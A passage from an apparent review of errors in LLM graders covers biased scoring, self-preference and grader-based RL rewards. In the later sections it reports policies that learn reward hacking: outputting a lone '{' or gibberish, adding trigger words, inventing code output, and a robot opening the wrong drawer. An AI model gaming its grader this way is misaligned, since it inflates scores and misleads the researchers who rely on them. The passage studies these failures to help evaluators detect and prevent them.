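Putting these rates into the formula, with Qwen as policy A and Gemma 3 as policy B, shows how much each term contributed. Figures are in percentage points, and positive ones favour Gemma 3.

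| Subject and grader | True gap | Shrunken gain | False-accept term | True-accept term | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −4.6 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −18.5 | −15.6 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −17.5 | −12.2 | −11.5 |
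| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.3 | +2.5 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −2.7 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +0.5 | +9.7 | +2.2 | +12.3 | +9.3 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

The predicted gaps differ from the measured ones because the error rates come from the calibration questions and the scores come from the remaining questions. Rounding also shifts some totals by 0.1.

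In biology, the true-accept term caused the reversal. Both graders accepted nearly all of Qwen's right answers but only three-quarters of Gemma 3's. Under Mistral Large, the gap between these acceptance rates was 24.2 points, with an interval from 17.9 to 30.7. Fiedler highlights the graders' low specificity for Gemma 3, meaning they accepted many of its wrong answers. Accepting those answers helps explain the low J, but it raised Gemma 3's score.

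A larger true lead would not have put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen in the graded scores. If the graders still accepted 74.6 percent of its right answers, Gemma 3 would score 74.6 percent even with every answer correct, which is below Qwen's score under either grader.

The engineering questions show the risk of using a permissive grader with weak policies. Both policies answered fewer than 40 percent of them correctly, so the false-accept term had a large weight. Mistral Large accepted 36.3 percent of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 20.4 percent of Qwen's, and its grades showed a gap of 9.3 points when the true gap was 1.2.

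On law, Mistral Large overstated both policies' accuracy by about 39 points, yet it measured a gap of 2.5 points between them, close to the true gap of 2.6. This isn't evidence that shared errors cancel in a comparison, because a grader with such low discrimination would have shrunk the gap to about half a point if its error rates were the same for both policies. Fiedler calls this match a coincidence, and says the same of the accurate engineering result under Gemma 4, where the two error terms offset each other. Across the four subjects and two graders, six of the eight intervals around the measured gap exclude the true gap.

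Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the policies. In biology the check gives a clear warning, since J was lower for Gemma 3 by 0.289 under Mistral Large and 0.347 under Gemma 4, and both intervals exclude zero. In mathematics the differences were 0.119 and 0.030 and both intervals include zero, so the check gives no clear warning, even though the measured gap was significant and in the wrong direction under both graders.

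Comparing s and f separately is more informative than comparing J, because both can shift in the same direction and leave J almost unchanged. In mathematics, Mistral Large's true-accept rate was 6.0 points lower for Gemma 3, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.9, so comparing the rates separately would have given a warning that J did not. With Gemma 4 as the grader, the difference was 4.1 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Using Qwen's error rates to correct Gemma 3's scores made the gaps in mathematics and biology even less accurate.

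### Why a second grader did not catch the error

In both mathematics and biology, the two graders gave the same wrong order. A researcher who used Gemma 4 to check Mistral Large would have become more confident in a false result. The near-identical rankings in Rhodes and Singer's experiment, which had no human labels, are therefore less reassuring.

The two graders accepted the same share of Gemma 3's right biology answers, 74.6 percent. This suggests that something in the remaining answers led both graders to reject them. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right letter through reasoning that was incomplete or partly wrong. Fiedler doesn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the graders were asked about the reasoning, while the answer key records only the letter.

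If so, some of these rejections were reasonable judgments of the reasoning, even though they were errors as measurements of accuracy. The result would then apply fully to anyone who uses judgments of the reasoning to estimate accuracy, but less to graders that compare a final answer with a key.

Fiedler also picked the two policies because they were similarly accurate, so smaller grading errors could reverse their order. This means the eight comparisons don't show how often graders reverse results in general. Still, two graders, each larger than the policies, treated those policies very differently.

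### Harder questions remain

The grader's error rates can differ between policies even if it isn't biased toward either. Suppose 300 of policy A's 600 wrong answers are on easy questions, where the grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, and 300 are on hard ones, where it accepts 50 percent. The grader's overall false-accept rate for policy A is then 30 percent, as in the running example.

Policy B gets 100 more of the 1,000 questions right, a true gain of 10 points. If all 100 are easy questions, the grader accepted 10 of the earlier wrong answers and now accepts 98 of the correct ones, so the measured gain is 8.8 points. B's remaining wrong answers are then mostly on hard questions, which raises its false-accept rate to 34 percent. If all 100 are hard questions, the number of accepted answers rises from 50 to 98, so the measured gain is only 4.8 points, and B's false-accept rate falls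 to 26 percent.

Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect. A diagnostic test often performs differently on mild and severe cases, so its error rates depend on the mix of patients. In this example, the effect can't reverse the ranking of A and B, because B keeps all of A's right answers and the grader tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones on every kind of question. But it can still make one training method look nearly twice as effective as another when both fix the same number of mistakes.

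A grader's severity can also vary with the quality of what it grades, as it did in both *CyclicJudge* and the essay audit. This has a similar effect on marks, since the grader then treats a better policy more harshly or more leniently because it is better.

### Shared mistakes

A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to miss a mistake it would make itself. A comment on the forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that this can explain why models favour their own answers. To check an answer, the grader in effect answers the question again and compares the two results. Two copies of one model give the same answer more often than two different models do, so a grader is more likely to accept an answer from a copy of itself, whether or not the answer is correct.

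In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders also favour other models that resemble them. They used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. The analysis covered 39 policies, each of which answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Nine graders, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The multiple-choice answers gave a separate measure of each policy's accuracy and its similarity to each grader.

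Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The similarity measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each put an average probability of 50 percent on the correct option in a test with ten options per question. If their answers are independent, they both choose the correct option 25 percent of the time and the same wrong option about 2.8 percent of the time, so they agree about 27.8 percent of the time. If they actually agree 60 percent of the time, κ is (0.600 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or about 0.45. A κ of zero means they agree as often as independent models would. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities the models assign to each option, so the measure also reflects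 how confident the models are.

Every grader tended to give higher scores to policies that resembled it more, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this could reflect accuracy, because better policies also tend to resemble capable graders. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation remained statistically significant for all nine graders. It was between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four graders with more than 30 billion parameters and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five smaller ones.

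One of their examples resembles the running example. Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B right on 71 percent of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B on 51 percent. If we take those as the true accuracies and assume the grader accepted 98 percent of right answers from both, it must have accepted about 52 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and 35 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. These rates are approximate because answer options make a question easier, so free-text accuracy was probably lower.

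A correlation across models cannot prove that shared mistakes caused the higher scores, because similar models may also share a writing style. An experiment in *Prior Prejudice*, from the UIUC Conversational AI Lab, gives more direct evidence that a grader's beliefs affect its verdicts. The lab trained models on documents about a fictional character, so there were no true facts about the character to learn. Favourable documents raised the models' later ratings and unfavourable ones lowered them. According to the lab, a model trained on praise for a company or public figure will also rate arguments for that company or person as more persuasive, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

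A model's similarity to the grader can also change during training. If a new method trains a small model on answers written by the grader, the model may learn some of the grader's mistakes, while a baseline trained on other data does not. Training a model to score well with the grader can have a related effect, because it rewards mistakes the grader misses.

### Self-preference

A grader that favours its own answers will distort any comparison in which it is also one of the policies. This bias is hard to separate from quality, since a strong model may choose its own answer because the answer is better.

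*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was among the twenty, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Three human experts grouped answers by quality in cases chosen to be difficult, and they agreed with this classification on 79.8 percent of pairs.

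Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, twice, with the order swapped. Only a choice that stayed the same in both orders counted. LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of such pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave each model pairs of answers from two other models and measured how often it firmly chose the one designated in advance. LongCat's baseline was 43.4 percent, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points.

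LongCat was at one extreme and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other, choosing its own answer 22.9 points less often than the baseline. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers to a significant degree, and three showed no clear bias. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

Subtracting the baseline probably does not remove a general preference for a certain length or style, though they argue that it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the grader chose consistently, whatever style it favors. If a grader favors long answers and writes long answers itself, that still counts as self-preference. Whether the bias comes from self-preference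 or a general preference for style matters little when comparing policies, because the grader gives one policy extra credit either way.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform pattern in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favour itself merely because it writes well.

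All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table shows the published results converted to average places, where 1 is best.

| Model | Place under its own grading | Place under the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
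| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The other graders ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers close to fifth on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers second on average. Claude Opus 5 put itself first almost every time, but the other graders already ranked it second on average, so this measure could show a bias of only about one place.

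A grader can be severe overall and still favor its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, because it marked other models' answers even more harshly. Comparing its scores for its own answers with its scores for another model's cancels its overall severity but not its extra severity towards the other model.

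Hiding the authors' names did not reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them on 200 of the questions. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the text rather than to the names. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference. Self-preference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with conversation length.

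The two studies differ on whether self-preference is universal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most critical of its own answers among the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places too high. The studies used different models and tasks, and one study's standard of comparison was a pair of outside models, while the other's was the other seven graders. Neither used human experts to decide which answers were better, and doctors have not finished reviewing the medical answers. In both studies, the size of the bias varied greatly from one grader to another.

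A stronger model that grades two weaker ones is usually not one of the policies, but it may be related to one. In the medical study, the two graders from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher on average than graders from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's preference for its own answers. If the two graders count equally, however, the 1.27 and 1.22 figures imply that a model ranked its sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher than unrelated graders did, and its own about 1.4 places higher.

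A family relationship doesn't always help. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 understated the accuracy of the older Gemma 3 and overstated Qwen's.

### Length and style

A new training method often changes how a policy writes as well as how often it is right. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher on the 0-to-5 scale. Ansari and colleagues calculated this within each question and grader, adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. In the simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.66 to 3.00 places better.

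At the rate for single answers, a method that made answers 20 percent longer would gain about 0.16 points, or 3 percent of the scale, with no improvement in accuracy. This probably overestimates the bias, because longer medical answers can be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that gives better evidence that length itself raises scores. In that experiment, long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

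Models favoured their own single answers less when those were longer than usual, but favoured their own consultations more when those were longer. The effects of length and authorship therefore do not simply add together, and adjusting scores for length would not remove the bias towards particular models.

More direct evidence for yes-or-no verdicts comes from Qwen3-8B, the weak grader that accepted more wrong answers when given the policy's reasoning. If a new method makes a policy show more of its reasoning, part of the gain measured with such a grader could come from a higher false-accept rate.

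These causes are likely to be weaker when both policies are versions of the same small model, as on BrowseComp-Plus, than when they come from different developers. Two versions usually share much of their knowledge and style, and neither is more closely related to the grader. They may still differ in features that affect the grader's errors if the new method trains on the grader's own text or makes the responses much longer.

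## When the grader also supplies the training reward

Two versions of the same small model are often similar enough for a grader to treat them alike. This is less likely when one version was trained on the grader's verdicts, because it may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. In the most common training method, a constant error in the reward cancels exactly, but false accepts do not cancel this way because they raise the reward for only some answers.

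### What cancels within a group of answers

GRPO, the method behind the BrowseComp-Plus baseline, compares each answer with the others in its group by calculating an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a grader adds the same amount to every reward in the group, the mean rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. If it multiplies every reward by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor.

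Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a question and three are right. One grader judges them all correctly but adds 0.25 to every reward. Another accepts the three right answers and two of the wrong ones. Both raise the average reward by 0.25, but they teach the policy different things:

| Answers | Advantage, 0.25 added to every reward | Advantage, two wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +1.29 | +0.77 |
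| 2 wrong, accepted by the second grader | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong, rejected by both | −0.77 | −1.29 |

The constant has no effect. The two false accepts reward two wrong answers that should have been penalized, and they also reduce the reward for the right ones. The solution that gave 31 pictures instead of 41 would have earned as much as a correct one.

On average, a right answer earns a reward of s and a wrong one earns f, so the expected gap is J. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty training rewards. They write that subtracting the group mean removes the false-accept rate and leaves a signal scaled by J. The same result holds for two policies that share a grader, but here the comparison is between answers from one policy.

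GRPO also cancels one way of correcting the reward. A researcher who knows the error rates can make the reward right on average by subtracting f from each reward and dividing by J, but GRPO's group calculation removes this shift and rescaling if they are applied before it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) therefore applies its corrections after the group calculation. In an experiment with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the corrected training runs did better than an uncorrected run and nearly as well as one with accurate rewards.

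### How much signal a permissive grader leaves

When a grader gives every answer in a group the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. If the answers are independent and the questions equally hard, the share of groups of eight in which this happens is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the measured accuracy. The table covers a policy with a true accuracy of 40 percent. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the table's last column uses this formula.

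| Grader | J | Answers accepted | Groups with no signal | Accepted answers that are wrong | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 40.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 2.04 |
| Strict (s = 0.90, f = 0.05) | 0.85 | 39.0% | 2.0% | 8% | 1.74 |
| Permissive (s = 0.98, f = 0.30) | 0.68 | 57.2% | 1.3% | 31% | 1.37 |
| s = 0.96, f = 0.75 | 0.21 | 83.4% | 23.4% | 54% | 0.56 |

The last grader accepts every answer in 23 percent of groups, so effort on those groups is wasted. The share grows as the policy improves, reaching 42 percent at a true accuracy of 70 percent, compared with 6 percent for a perfect grader. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes groups whose answers all get the same grade more common under any grader.

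More than half of the answers this grader rewards are wrong. The policy can still improve, because right answers earn a reward more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues model the process as a form of natural selection between right and wrong answers. In the notation used here, true accuracy changes at the rate

dθ/dt = η(J/σ)θ²(1 − θ)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100 percent however small J is, provided the policy sometimes finds a right answer. If J is zero, accuracy stays where it is, and if J is negative, it falls to zero. A poor grader with a positive J therefore slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

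Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and deliberately flipping some of the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But a real training run has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

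Some policies tolerate much more noise than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 percent under accurate rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

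Results with Qwen models need particular caution because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same problems when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen many of the problems before, or training may have strengthened a useful habit it already had. Either way, an accurate test can confirm that a policy improved without showing that it learned anything from its grader. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

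### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

The reassuring theory assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Wrong answers then earn less than the average reward whenever J is positive, because f is below p = f + Jθ. But f is an average over many kinds of wrong answer. If the grader accepts one kind at a rate above p, that kind earns more than the average reward, so training tends to make it more common.

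The strict grader in the running example accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. Suppose the wrong answers it accepts all contain a certain phrase, and the grader accepts every answer that contains it. A wrong answer with the phrase then gets the same reward as a right one. If training leads the policy to use the phrase in 60 percent of its wrong answers, f rises from 0.05 to 0.60 and J falls from 0.85 to 0.30, even though the grader has not changed.

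Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, which a program could check perfectly, and then added known faults to the program. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In another version, the program accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50 of 500, it was rewarding nearly 100 percent of wrong answers, and true accuracy levelled off below what accurate rewards achieved.

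Gupta and Joshi also had the program accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and continued to do mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like code and then invent the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. Under accurate rewards, accuracy was 85.6 percent.

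The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. Egashira and colleagues found that training collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and appeared mainly in worse-than-average answers. When common triggers appeared in better answers, accuracy usually levelled off instead.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final policy's quality. When the program accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the final policy was worse because the rewards pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low. A high J before training therefore does not show that a grader is safe to train against.

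A policy can also learn to avoid false rejects. When the program rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. Real graders have milder faults of this kind, such as rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Training against such a grader raises the true-accept rate as well as accuracy, so part of the measured gain comes from better formatting.

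### Why comparisons with an untrained baseline are most at risk

Training against the grader changes its error rates on the trained policy's outputs, but not on an untrained baseline's. The same grader scores both, but it now favours the trained policy, which has had thousands of chances to learn what the grader accepts. This appears as a larger false-accept term in the three-term formula for unequal error rates.

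Suppose the permissive grader scores a baseline whose true accuracy is 40 percent, then scores a policy trained with that grader's rewards. The grader accepts 98 percent of correct answers from both models.

| Policy | True accuracy | False-accept rate | Measured accuracy | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 40% | 30% | 57.2% | |
| Trained, false-accept rate unchanged | 45% | 30% | 60.6% | +3.4 |
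| Trained, false-accept rate doubled | 45% | 60% | 77.1% | +19.9 |
| Trained, less accurate than before | 35% | 60% | 73.3% | +16.1 |

If the grader's error rates stay fixed during training, the measured gain is smaller than the true gain. Once the policy has learned to trigger the grader's mistakes, its scores can rise sharply even though it has become worse. Comparing two policies that were both trained against the grader avoids some of this problem, but one method may exploit the grader faster or train for longer.

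The false-accept rate does not always rise during training. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi on Python problems, the tests let some faulty programs through. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy under better tests differed by only 0.20 points. The share of falsely accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps. The inflated rewards did little harm, apparently because the policy did not learn to produce such programs reliably.

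### Mathematics graders checked by GPT-4o

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known answers. They started with fixed rules for matching its answers to the known ones. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on one difficult dataset they rejected 22 percent of the right ones. To recover these, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter model review every answer the rules rejected. This grader was smaller than the model being trained, unlike most graders considered here, but it had the correct answer to compare against.

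They tested this small grader as released and after further training on verification. On a fixed set of rejected answers, the further training raised the share of correct answers it found from 49 to 62 percent, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68 to 73 percent.

During policy training, GPT-4o regularly scored answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent grader. It had agreed closely with human markers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The table shows the policy's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

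| Grader used in training | Best benchmark accuracy | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0% | |
| Rules only | 55.0% | Close throughout |
| Rules and small grader as released | 57.3% | Close throughout |
| Rules and further-trained small grader | 55.6% | Far too high after about 450 iterations |

Adding the released grader gave a 2.3-point gain over the rules alone. The gain held up in the independent check, and more training did not eliminate it. The gain was 3.6 points on science questions, where the rules missed more right answers.

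The further-trained grader looked better before the policy was trained but failed during that training. The policy learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The training reward jumped while the score from GPT-4o fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed.

The released grader had similar weaknesses. In a later test, it accepted about 24 percent of answers that were little more than an empty symbol. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find and exploit this weakness. A stronger policy might therefore exploit a grader that was used in an earlier successful training run.

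Another 3-billion-parameter grader, xVerify, was much harder to fool. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for a misleading answer to influence. When xVerify supplied the reward, the gap between its verdicts and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004 throughout training and did not grow. The policy reached 21.7 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and did not collapse late in training.

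### A weak and a strong grader for medical answers

For long answers in medicine or science, researchers often give the grader a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under two graders, with everything else unchanged. The weaker grader was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

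A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the resulting answers with the same rubrics but took no part in the training. Before training, the weaker grader agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria, while the stronger grader agreed on 92.1 percent in both fields.

Every 25 iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as false if all three panel members rejected it.

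| Training grader | False share of new credits, medicine | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. False credits may have increased partly because the policy was running out of real improvements, so more of the new credits came from borderline criteria. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. False credits increased similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

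When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the training reward, that reward stayed close to the panel's score. The HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, reaching 0.316. The stronger grader still gave some false credits, but the policy didn't learn to earn more of them. Each combination had only one training run, so these results do not show how much outcomes vary between runs.

Both graders sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer had not stated, or mistook a related topic for the required claim. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one.

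The panel could reveal errors in applying the rubric, but not faults in the rubric itself, because it used the same one. With the rubric, the panel preferred the policy trained by the stronger grader to the untrained policy on 85.8 percent of the medical prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

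About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, so longer answers had more ways to earn credit. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to such criteria. The gain under the stronger grader therefore held up in two independent tests that used rubrics, but did not hold up in a test without a rubric.

### Whether a larger grader prevents exploitation

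The idea that a policy can raise its reward while its real quality falls predates today's model graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it by treating one reward model as the true measure of quality and training policies against imperfect copies of it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to vary the size of the grader. They had GPT-OSS-120B score answers from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. These graders supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies independently.

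Most policies eventually earned almost full marks from the grader that trained them. When the grader did not reason before scoring, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose for a while and then fell, whatever the grader's size. Larger graders delayed the fall and raised the peak. Stopping at the right time could therefore preserve a real gain, but the training reward did not indicate when to stop.

Policies trained with graders that reasoned before scoring got high marks from GPT-OSS-120B as well, but they had learned to write answers that fooled it. Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers did little to predict the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning graders. The largest non-reasoning grader had an agreement score of 87.8, compared with 89.3 for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader. GPT-OSS-120B was also a weaker independent check than it appeared, because the reasoning graders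 had learned from its explanations as well as its scores and could have inherited its weaknesses. An independent grader is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the training grader.

Better graders do help in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which graders that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than before training, while graders that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model grader mattered most for mathematics answers that are hard to check with rules.

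A grader's accuracy does not measure how easily a policy can discover the grader's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this directly by adding known biases to a grader. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict, before training, which known faults a policy will exploit.

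### An analogue from robotics

A robot experiment shows how a real gain and a learned mistake can increase together during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained robot policies with Robometer, a model that watches camera images and estimates whether the robot has followed its instruction. The experiment is an analogue of the language-model case, since the grader judges images instead of text and the main experiments use PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that does not compare answers within a group. The advantage of the robot setting is that a simulator records exactly what happened.

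The robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows how these rates changed under different rewards. RoboReward-8B is a second image-based grader.

| Reward used in training | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
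| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policy trained with Robometer's reward succeeded more often, so a test that counted only successes would have correctly shown a gain. But it would have missed the matching rise in wrong-drawer attempts. Those failures would also raise the trained policy's score if Robometer were used to compare the policies.

Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both far above the scores of ordinary failures, in which the robot achieved little. The average for all attempts was 0.32. Training turned some of the ordinary failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer attempts.

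Luo and colleagues turned this into a check they could run before training. They compared the average reward for a mistake with the average reward for the outcomes it could replace. If the mistake scored higher, they predicted that training would make it more common. Their predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and they had made seven of them before training.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube sat nearby as a decoy. The check predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements. With the same grader and training method throughout, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69 percent of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20 percent, while in the other two the rate fell from 18 percent to zero.

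They also found a fix for the drawer task. After each attempt, the simulator put every drawer except the requested one back in its original position, and Robometer scored new images of the scene. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned a high reward. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

The difference also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.8 percent for those trained with the repaired reward. Success rates were almost the same, at 17.5 percent with the original reward and 18.3 percent with the repaired one.

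## Correcting the score and testing the comparison

A researcher can run some checks on a comparison without reference labels, but these reveal only some of the grader's errors. Correcting a score requires labels, and correcting a comparison usually requires them for both policies.

### Regrading the stored answers

The easiest check is to have a grader from another model family regrade the same answers from both policies. This can expose errors specific to one grader, but not errors that both make, as when both of Fiedler's graders ranked the same wrong policy first in biology.

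Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often graders from different companies make the same mistake. They compared Jev, a classifier that picks from a fixed list of answers and writes no text, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four rated the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, which people had already rated. From each of seven sets of ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 percent. If the errors were unrelated, about 50 percent would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95 percent of the errors.

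Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the human raters also disagreed on most of the items. A jury that took the median of several graders' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than its best grader.

### Keeping the grader's version fixed

A new version of a grader can shift every score, as happened in the essay audit, so the same version should grade both policies. To compare a new policy with a published baseline, a researcher should therefore regrade the baseline's stored answers instead of copying its old score.

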